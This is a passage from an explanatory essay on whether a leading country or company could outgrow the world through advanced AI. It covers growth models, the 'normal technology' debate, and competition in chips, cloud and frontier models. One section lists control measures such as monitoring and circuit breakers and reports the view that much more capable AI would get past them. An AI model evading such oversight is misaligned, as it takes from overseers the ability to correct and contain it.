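No country is self-sufficient. The United States would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, before it could cut itself off. Davidson replies that this setback could be worth accepting if economies were doubling every year or faster, since it would soon be over.

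He finds imitation the most convincing objection. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that the model performed better with more computing time, made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign customers can train their own models on the answers they buy, and engineers can take apart a robot or a chip. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. If an American AI system teaches a German factory to build advanced robots, the robots and the equipment for making more of them will be in Germany.

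A leading government would therefore have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to attempt this, by extending today's controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

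The leader's secrets might become harder to steal. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. The leader could also use its AI to defend its computers better. That is plausible once research is fully automated, but people will know the secrets until then. AI is also easy to copy, so a thief who stole one model could run millions of AI researchers, just as the leader does, given enough chips.

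Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. In his example, a company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, which then doubles every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. He originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI arrived, and thought a company was unlikely to outgrow the world. In a later note he called fast enough growth more plausible if a software explosion came first. The company would also have to fend off its own government throughout.

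One of his suggestions is that a country with 90% of world output could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials before others caught up. It could then keep them after losing its technological advantage. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. Governments can't do anything close to this now, but the argument needs some scarce resource of this kind, because followers can eventually match a lead in knowledge alone.

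### RAND's model of a widening lead

Sytsma based his account of decisive economic advantage on a model of two economies, a leader and a follower. Write x for the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, and z for its advantage in deployment, meaning how much productive work AI does across the economy. Both are logarithms, so 0 means that the two sides are equal and 0.69 means that the leader is twofold ahead. Once the initial head start has faded, and if there is enough hardware, the yearly changes are

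change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z.

The number λx (lambda-x) describes how the quality gap changes by itself. It is negative if the follower catches up through imitation, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. It is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. λz (lambda-z) is the equivalent number for deployment, and Sytsma always makes it negative. β (beta) measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, and ρ (rho) measures how much improvements in AI speed up deployment.

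The gaps close only if two conditions hold:

- λx + λz is below zero (the trace condition), so the two advantages tend to fade when taken together.
- λx × λz is greater than β × ρ (the determinant condition), so they fade faster than they reinforce each other.

The determinant condition explains how a lead can widen without an explosion. Suppose both λs are negative, so each advantage would fade by itself. The quality gap still grows if wider use adds more to it than imitation takes away, and the deployment gap grows if better AI adds more to it than the follower's own adoption takes away. Both can happen at once only if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, and contrasts it with a "scaling wall", where AI progress stalls and the follower catches up:

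| Scenario | β × ρ | λx × λz | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | The lead widens |
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | The lead fades |

The minus signs cancel in the third column. With the flywheel, a leader that starts twofold ahead in both quality and deployment is about fourfold ahead after one year and 17-fold ahead after two. With the scaling wall, its lead falls to about 1.4-fold after four years.

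Chips, data centres and electricity would soon limit deployment in the flywheel case, so Sytsma adds an equation for hardware. A richer leader can build more hardware and deploy more AI, which improves its AI and raises its income again. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, this slower loop widens the lead if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). μ (mu) is how strongly a lead in income feeds hardware investment, and λh is how fast a hardware lead fades. With the flywheel's numbers, the first quantity is 0.09 and the second is 0.02, so the lead widens. A chip shortage would slow the leader, but might also protect it from a follower with less money to spend on chips.

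#### The simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen numbers and followed each run for 20 years. He varied the length of the head start from 3 months to 24, and whether investment responded quickly or slowly to higher productivity. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead widens, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
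|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded, but it made extreme gaps more common. To go from equality to a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Of the 2,024 runs that reached that gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. The hardware loop produced another 80. The development flywheel alone produced only 2, because deployment usually outgrew the available hardware.

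These shares mostly reflect the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. He drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, and says there is no empirical precedent for either. When λx is negative, the opposing product λx × λz cannot exceed 0.108, because the largest values he allowed were 0.30 and 0.36. The product β × ρ is above 0.108 in about 65% of draws, so with plentiful hardware at least that share diverges by assumption. Adding the other draws in which λx is positive raises the minimum to about 87%. The share in the simulations was nearer 80% because scarce hardware stopped some leads from widening.

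The range for λx matters even more. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws, or about 2,500 runs, include an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500. The model therefore shows that an extreme lead is possible without an explosion, but it rarely produced one that way. The model also isn't independent evidence that an explosion will happen, because Sytsma based the upper limit of the range on Eth and Davidson's estimates. To set that limit, he assumed that half of software progress matters for the general quality of technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation. Halving either fraction would halve the limit.

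"Decisive" also covers some modest outcomes. In the runs where the lead widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. The model's follower also doesn't imitate more as it falls further behind, even though it would have more to copy. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would turn an endlessly growing gap into a very large but finite one. He also assumes that AI does what its owners intend, so no leader loses its advantage by losing control of its systems.

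#### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years:

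| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed, it still delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Acting earlier helped, and with an explosion, strong denial worked in about a quarter of cases if the follower applied it early enough.

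These results also depend heavily on the assumptions. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, but Sytsma's positive values of λx run up to 0.50, so this reduction removes the explosion for only about 8% of them. Nobody has measured how much real export controls would change λx or β. It's also unclear whether a follower could impose such controls, whereas the United States, usually considered the leader in AI, already restricts exports of advanced chips, which would tend to widen the gap.

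## Why might advanced AI spread like earlier technologies?

In RAND's model, a lead widens because improvements in AI quickly lead to wider use across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they accept that AI will keep getting more capable and that its methods may sometimes improve suddenly. But they argue that benefits and harms mostly arise when people use AI, and that past general-purpose technologies took decades to spread.

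In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They leave out military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis. Their thesis is therefore of little use to a government that fears a rival's AI-guided weapons, even if AI spreads slowly through offices and hospitals.

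### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion because different things hold each of them back. A hospital can serve as an example:

| Stage | In a hospital | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find a better way to predict illness from medical records | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
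| Innovation | A company turns the method into a warning system | Some errors appear only in real use |
| Adoption | Doctors start relying on the warnings | Habits, training and trust |
| Diffusion | Most hospitals reorganise their work around the system | Budgets, liability, regulators and professional rules |

Epic, an American medical-records company, built a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still rely on simple statistical techniques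 that are decades old.

Learning from the real world is slow too. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but it took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every industry, and sometimes in every firm.

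One economic argument for gradual spread is that automating a task makes it cheap, and people then move to tasks AI can't yet do. The set of valuable tasks keeps changing, so AI never takes over most of the economy at once. The argument holds only while people remain better than AI at something others will pay for.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. (The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people.) A hospital needs months of meetings to buy a sepsis system, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical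 decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably differ in their respondents and their definitions of use, but neither shows doctors handing decisions over to AI.

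The AI Futures Project has a better point about cars. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes after only 10 or 20 hours of practice, so the two decades may only reflect how much data current AI needs to learn anything. More efficient learners would need less practice, but they would still have to wait for facts that nobody knows yet. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, even a cleverer researcher's better-designed trial would take at least five years to find them.

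### Why electric motors did little for factories at first

Electricity is the usual example of slow diffusion. Companies were selling electric light and running generating stations in New York and London by the early 1880s, but according to the History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity.

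A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts running through the building. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so owners stacked the machines on several floors close to the engine. The shafts all turned together, even if only one machine was in use.

At first, many factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but fuel was a small part of their costs. Suppose power is 3% of a factory's costs and wages are 40%. Halving the power bill saves 1.5% of total costs. If a new layout lets the same workers make 25% more goods, the wage cost of each item falls by a fifth, which saves 8% of the total cost per item.

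The new layout became possible when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could build on one storey, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Workers gained more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained. But owners had little reason to scrap a sound steam-powered building, and engineers and managers needed years of trial and error to learn what worked.

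Electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899, a little over half around 1920 and almost 80% by 1929. Over roughly the same three decades, annual growth in output per factory worker rose from 1.5% to 5.1%, according to Catalini, who studies the economics of innovation at MIT. Electricity was one of several causes, since wages rose and assembly lines spread in the same years. David credited it with about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

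Advanced AI might be able to redesign the company that adopts it, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. The AI Futures Project notes that people can already consult AI much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, with little reorganisation, and expects superintelligent AI to help with bureaucratic obstacles too. If so, companies could get through much of the trial and error faster. Entrepreneurs could also build new companies around AI from the start.

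AI can't easily supply other people's agreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. The obstacle is coordination between institutions, and better engineering advice wouldn't remove it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who treat AGI as a magic solvent for human institutions. Still, an AI that could do the work of architects, managers and lawyers would make reorganising much cheaper, so 40 years looks more like an upper limit for the spread of advanced AI than a forecast.

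### What the adoption figures show

OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. No earlier general-purpose technology reached so many people so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". They argue that a company can give hundreds of millions of people access overnight, but diffusion depends on how long people use the product and what they use it for. They also note that ChatGPT's growth slowed after it reached 100 million users in its first two months, and that it had only about 200 million a year later. The number then quadrupled in little over a year, which weakens their example.

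The figures for how much people use AI support Narayanan and Kapoor better. In an August 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Chatterji and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, and that more than 70% of the messages had nothing to do with work.

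Narayanan and Kapoor also report that fewer than 1% of users chose ChatGPT's "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure for free users only, and put the share of subscribers at 7%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made the choice automatic, and within days the shares rose to 7% and 24%. In this case, a product change quickly increased usage that had seemed to depend on a slow change in habits.

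Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by six points a year, it would reach 80% in about ten years, compared with three decades for electric motors. But this comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little, while the figures for motors measure the share of machinery they drove.

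Effects on output and profit lag further behind. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (results published by MIT Sloan, September 2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This resembles early electric factories, where one step became more efficient but the rest of the process still limited output.

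One part of the labour market shows signs of harm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they saw no widespread displacement. Overall, the figures from 2025 and 2026 fit a technology that reaches people very fast but changes what they produce slowly. These figures are only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, however, because *AI 2027* predicts something similar until AI becomes far more capable.

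### What the two camps agree on

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), the two camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. By this they mean AI that can learn, adapt and work alone at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can, only faster and cheaper. They also agree that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

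Narayanan and Kapoor argue that strong AGI won't come out of a laboratory in the near future, because building it would require long experience in the real world. They don't claim that every possible AI would spread like electricity. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

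Progress on tests can't settle whether advanced AI will spread like earlier technologies. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on almost all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on one with features OpenAI had designed. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as evidence of how close AI is to automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests leave out most of what makes a job difficult, so even a perfect score would not change their forecast much.

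AI companies' own use of AI could matter more than its adoption by other industries. The AI Futures Project thinks early use by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces would be enough for AI to transform the world. Laboratory staff are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can try a new model on the day it is ready. Anthropic's rapid move to AI-written code fits this account of laboratories. AI could speed up AI research even if hospitals and factories adopt it slowly.

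In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, in missing data, real-world experiments and institutions. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They have good evidence that a better model does not automatically change how a hospital works, but much less evidence that a laboratory with far better AI would need the hospital's cooperation to get further ahead of its rivals.

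### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what an AI system can do, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people acting with AI. Those who fear superintelligence assume that very capable AI will inevitably become powerful, and try to make it share human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

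They suggest many ordinary ways to do this:

- Auditors test a system before and during use.
- Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly.
- Circuit breakers stop it when it passes a set limit, as stock exchanges pause trading during a crash.
- Access rules give it only the files and permissions that a task requires.

They reject having a person approve every action an AI takes, because the person would soon approve everything without looking. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as factory workers went from manual labour to running machines.

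They also think markets often reward companies that keep their technology under control. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the self-driving business, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its permit and closed. But they offer social media as a counterexample. A crash is easy to trace to a car, whereas researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to people, so neither customers nor regulators put much pressure on social media companies.

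To make their view testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of what is possible should be exactly at human level. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This weakens the general idea that people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't quite refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that people often give to charity willingly.

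The AI Futures Project agrees that ordinary controls are useful for AI near human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI. Spam filters and good passwords can protect a company from common fraudsters, but not from a determined intelligence agency. On this view, the only reliable protection is an AI that wouldn't try to get past the controls.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people with AI will keep up with AI alone, some people may have much better AI than others. If a company keeps its best model for its own staff, they are also "people with AI". The distinction between capability and power therefore addresses the fear that machines will take over much better than the fear that one group of people will. Narayanan and Kapoor take the second fear seriously and list concentration of power among the dangers of AI as a normal technology.

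### Normal does not mean unregulated

Narayanan and Kapoor want more regulation than business as usual. They favour safety rules for each sector, independent audits, compulsory transparency for developers of high-stakes systems, accident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. If AI is a normal technology, they expect it to cause the kinds of harm that the Industrial Revolution did, including inequality and bad working conditions. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes, and predicts that people will misread the word "normal".

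"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as licences to build or distribute it and bans on open-weight models. The paper argues that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because too many people already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. It also warns that if everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everybody, as happened with computer worms when most of the world ran Windows.

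Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails, email providers can improve their filters and companies can limit what a stolen password gives access to. The model can't distinguish persuasive marketing from fraud. They admit that some of their measures, such as encouraging open models, would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an uncontrollable superintelligence. They recommend these measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

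The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but not of safety, arguing that AI's dangers could justify extraordinary limits on what companies may release. In a 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give three features that make a government measure extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect but nobody has yet shown.
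- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger they think the case for it must be. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they think rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions can't gain much more time than that. They compare AI with encryption software, which the US government treated as a dangerous export in the 1990s and which later made online banking possible.

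They also concede that while a hospital needs years to reorganise around AI, an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers. It often has in computer security. Programs that search for software flaws at superhuman speed have been free for years, and defenders gain more from them because they know their own systems best. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not an attacker used AI.

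Slow adoption would be a problem for defence, because schools, hospitals and small power companies would also be slow to adopt AI defences, while one skilled attacker can start at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute reply admits that these organisations are under-defended and that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. If restrictions can provide only a few months' delay, that may still be worth having, but the defenders would need to get much faster.

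### Will the inventors of AI get most of the value?

Even if AI spreads slowly, one company could still collect most of the gains. In an August 2026 article for Forward Future, Catalini argues that this won't happen, because AI models are easy to learn from and hard to protect. Profits should then go to the owners of scarce complementary assets, such as chips, customers and private data, as in Teece's framework.

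Catalini's main parallel is the Pennsylvania Railroad, one of the most powerful American companies of the 1870s. Most of the oil it carried belonged to John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. When an affiliate of the railroad started refining oil itself, Rockefeller moved his freight to other lines. The railroad cut its prices so far that it sometimes paid shippers more in rebates than it charged them. After a strike in 1877 drained the railroad's funds, Standard Oil bought the affiliate's assets. Catalini compares AI companies to the railroad, and businesses with valuable data and a lot of work for AI to Standard Oil, because those businesses can send their work to a cheaper model.

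He expects ordinary AI to become a cheap commodity, sold by the unit like electricity. For many tasks, once a model is good enough, price and fit with the customer's business matter more than further improvement. AI companies could still charge a premium in fields where a small advantage is worth a lot, such as computer security. But the biggest customers in those fields are governments, which can force a sale or nationalise a supplier. He also warns that the ability to comply with strict safety rules could become the scarce asset that protects large AI companies, since small rivals could not afford to comply.

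The railroad story shows that the owner of new infrastructure can lose to its customers, but not that the gains will be spread widely. Standard Oil soon controlled about 90% of American oil refining, and still had roughly two thirds of it when the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. If profits move from AI models to chips, a chip company could become similarly dominant. Catalini replies that high chip prices attract investment in new factories, although he accepts that these take time to build. His argument also relies on firms keeping knowledge that AI lacks. If advanced AI could work that knowledge out for itself, those firms would have much less bargaining power.

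### Does innovation need many independent attempts?

Economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that a technology makes less progress under a single controller. He says central control can work when everyone knows what to build, but breakthroughs need many people trying different things. The Soviet Union put the first person in space, then fell behind in computers, where its planned chip city of Zelenograd couldn't match the competing firms of Silicon Valley. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, but Japan had concentrated on improving existing processes and lost ground when the most important advances came in software.

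On this view, a company or state that shut out everyone else would slow its own progress, giving outsiders a chance to catch up. Frey's argument is much stronger if advanced AI needs several new ideas than if companies can build it mostly by scaling up existing methods. In the latter case, a single well-funded project might do as well as the Soviet space programme did at first.

Some of Frey's evidence for the second possibility is out of date. He notes that large language models scored only about 5% on ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles, even though they grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024, while smaller programs using other methods scored above 20%. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation was reporting that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original puzzles. This improvement doesn't show that size alone was enough, because competing developers had also found new ways to make models reason.

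A central project could also run many experiments at once, using copies of an AI researcher instead of rival firms. Copies of one model may share blind spots, and one management would still choose which results to pursue. But if the copies could explore as widely as independent companies do, secrecy would hurt the leader much less than it hurt Soviet planners.

Frey expects competition to need government support. He credits American antitrust policy with opening up computing by pushing IBM to sell software separately from its machines and by breaking up AT&T. For AI, he wants governments to make it easier for employees to leave for a rival or start their own firm, and to stop established companies from lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out.

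## Is one company winning the AI market so far?

No company leads at every level of the AI business. Nvidia, which makes its money from chips, is the closest to a monopoly as of late November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep overtaking one another in frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing. Applications, the products people use, are harder to measure but seem more open to newcomers.

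### Chips

Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run AI models. Its revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and 93% of it came from data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning it charged about four dollars for every dollar it directly spent on making what it sold. A seller with close competitors could not normally keep a margin that high. Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary, partly because Google and Amazon also make chips for their own use.

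Nvidia's rivals face two main obstacles. Programmers have been writing code for Nvidia's CUDA software since 2007, so moving to another chip takes work. Parts are also scarce. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the latest increase came mostly from multi-year contracts for memory. A newcomer with a better design would still have to find memory. The contracts are also a risk for Nvidia, which may be left with parts it can't use if demand falls.

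Nvidia's strongest challengers are its own customers. Google now sells its AI chips to other data-centre operators, and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) describes those sales as a meaningful contributor to the growth of Google's cloud business. Nvidia also depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, including Google's, using machines from ASML. The supply chain therefore contains several near-monopolies that depend on each other.

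### Data centres and cloud services

Synergy Research Group estimates that cloud providers took in $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. AI services accounted for about a third of that. Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share fell by only one percentage point over the year, but Amazon lost three points and Google gained three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

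Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. On Synergy's figures, the cloud market scores roughly 1,350. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

New firms are entering the market. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had a 3% share. Anthropic and CoreWeave had 2% each. CoreWeave is one of the "neoclouds", which specialise in computing for AI. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) counts nine neoclouds among the world's 40 largest cloud providers. According to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026), they had only 5% of the whole market early in the year, but a substantially larger share of its AI segments.

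More competition in cloud services may help Nvidia. Its sales to neoclouds and other smaller customers almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, and few of these buyers could design their own chips as Google did.

The largest companies are also spending sums that few others can match. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than they spent in 2025, according to another Tom's Hardware report citing Financial Times figures. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon alone would spend $220 billion.

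### Frontier models

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and topped Epoch AI's index of model capability for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of another 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. These 17 models each led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

This count makes the contest between companies look more open than it was. It includes changes between models from the same company, such as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini at the top. Release dates and scores from Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI led from September 2024 to November 2025, except for a few weeks in spring 2025 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead. Epoch also counts a change of leader even if the difference is tiny. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, and each score was uncertain by several points. Still,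 OpenAI lost the lead in November 2025 despite having far more users than its rivals.

The latest rankings are also close at the top. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, published a new version of its index on 27 October, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's best model 50. Six models from five companies led at least one of the nine tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

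Users see things a little differently. Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the last full week of November, Google had the top three models overall, while Anthropic led in coding the visible part of websites, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking. Arena's scores work like chess ratings. If one model is d points ahead of another, the expected share of votes for it is

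1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The top model overall had 1,527 points and the tenth had 1,501, which implies that users would prefer the top model about 54% of the time. In website coding, the leader had 1,822 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model from China, had 1,659, which implies that users would prefer the leader about 72% of the time. Whether a customer has real alternatives therefore depends a lot on the task.

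### Open-weight models and distillation

A customer with a copy of an open-weight model has an alternative that no supplier can withdraw. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its earlier study. To measure the gap on each day, it took that day's best open-weight model and found the last date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better.

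That test resolves doubtful cases in favor of the open-weight model. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag grew to six months. The average capability gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of about 14 points a year.

Even this may understate the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. It also notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. The new version of the Artificial Analysis index supports the first point. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, and the gap between the leader and the best model from an open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, had not yet released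 the weights. The best model that anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese model has never led Epoch AI's index. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average.

One reason followers stay fairly close is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to a large number of questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. If they do it with a competitor's model, they get some of the benefit of its expensive training for the price of the answers. American AI companies forbid this in their terms of service, but it's hard to tell a customer who is collecting training data from one who just asks a lot of questions. In February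 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

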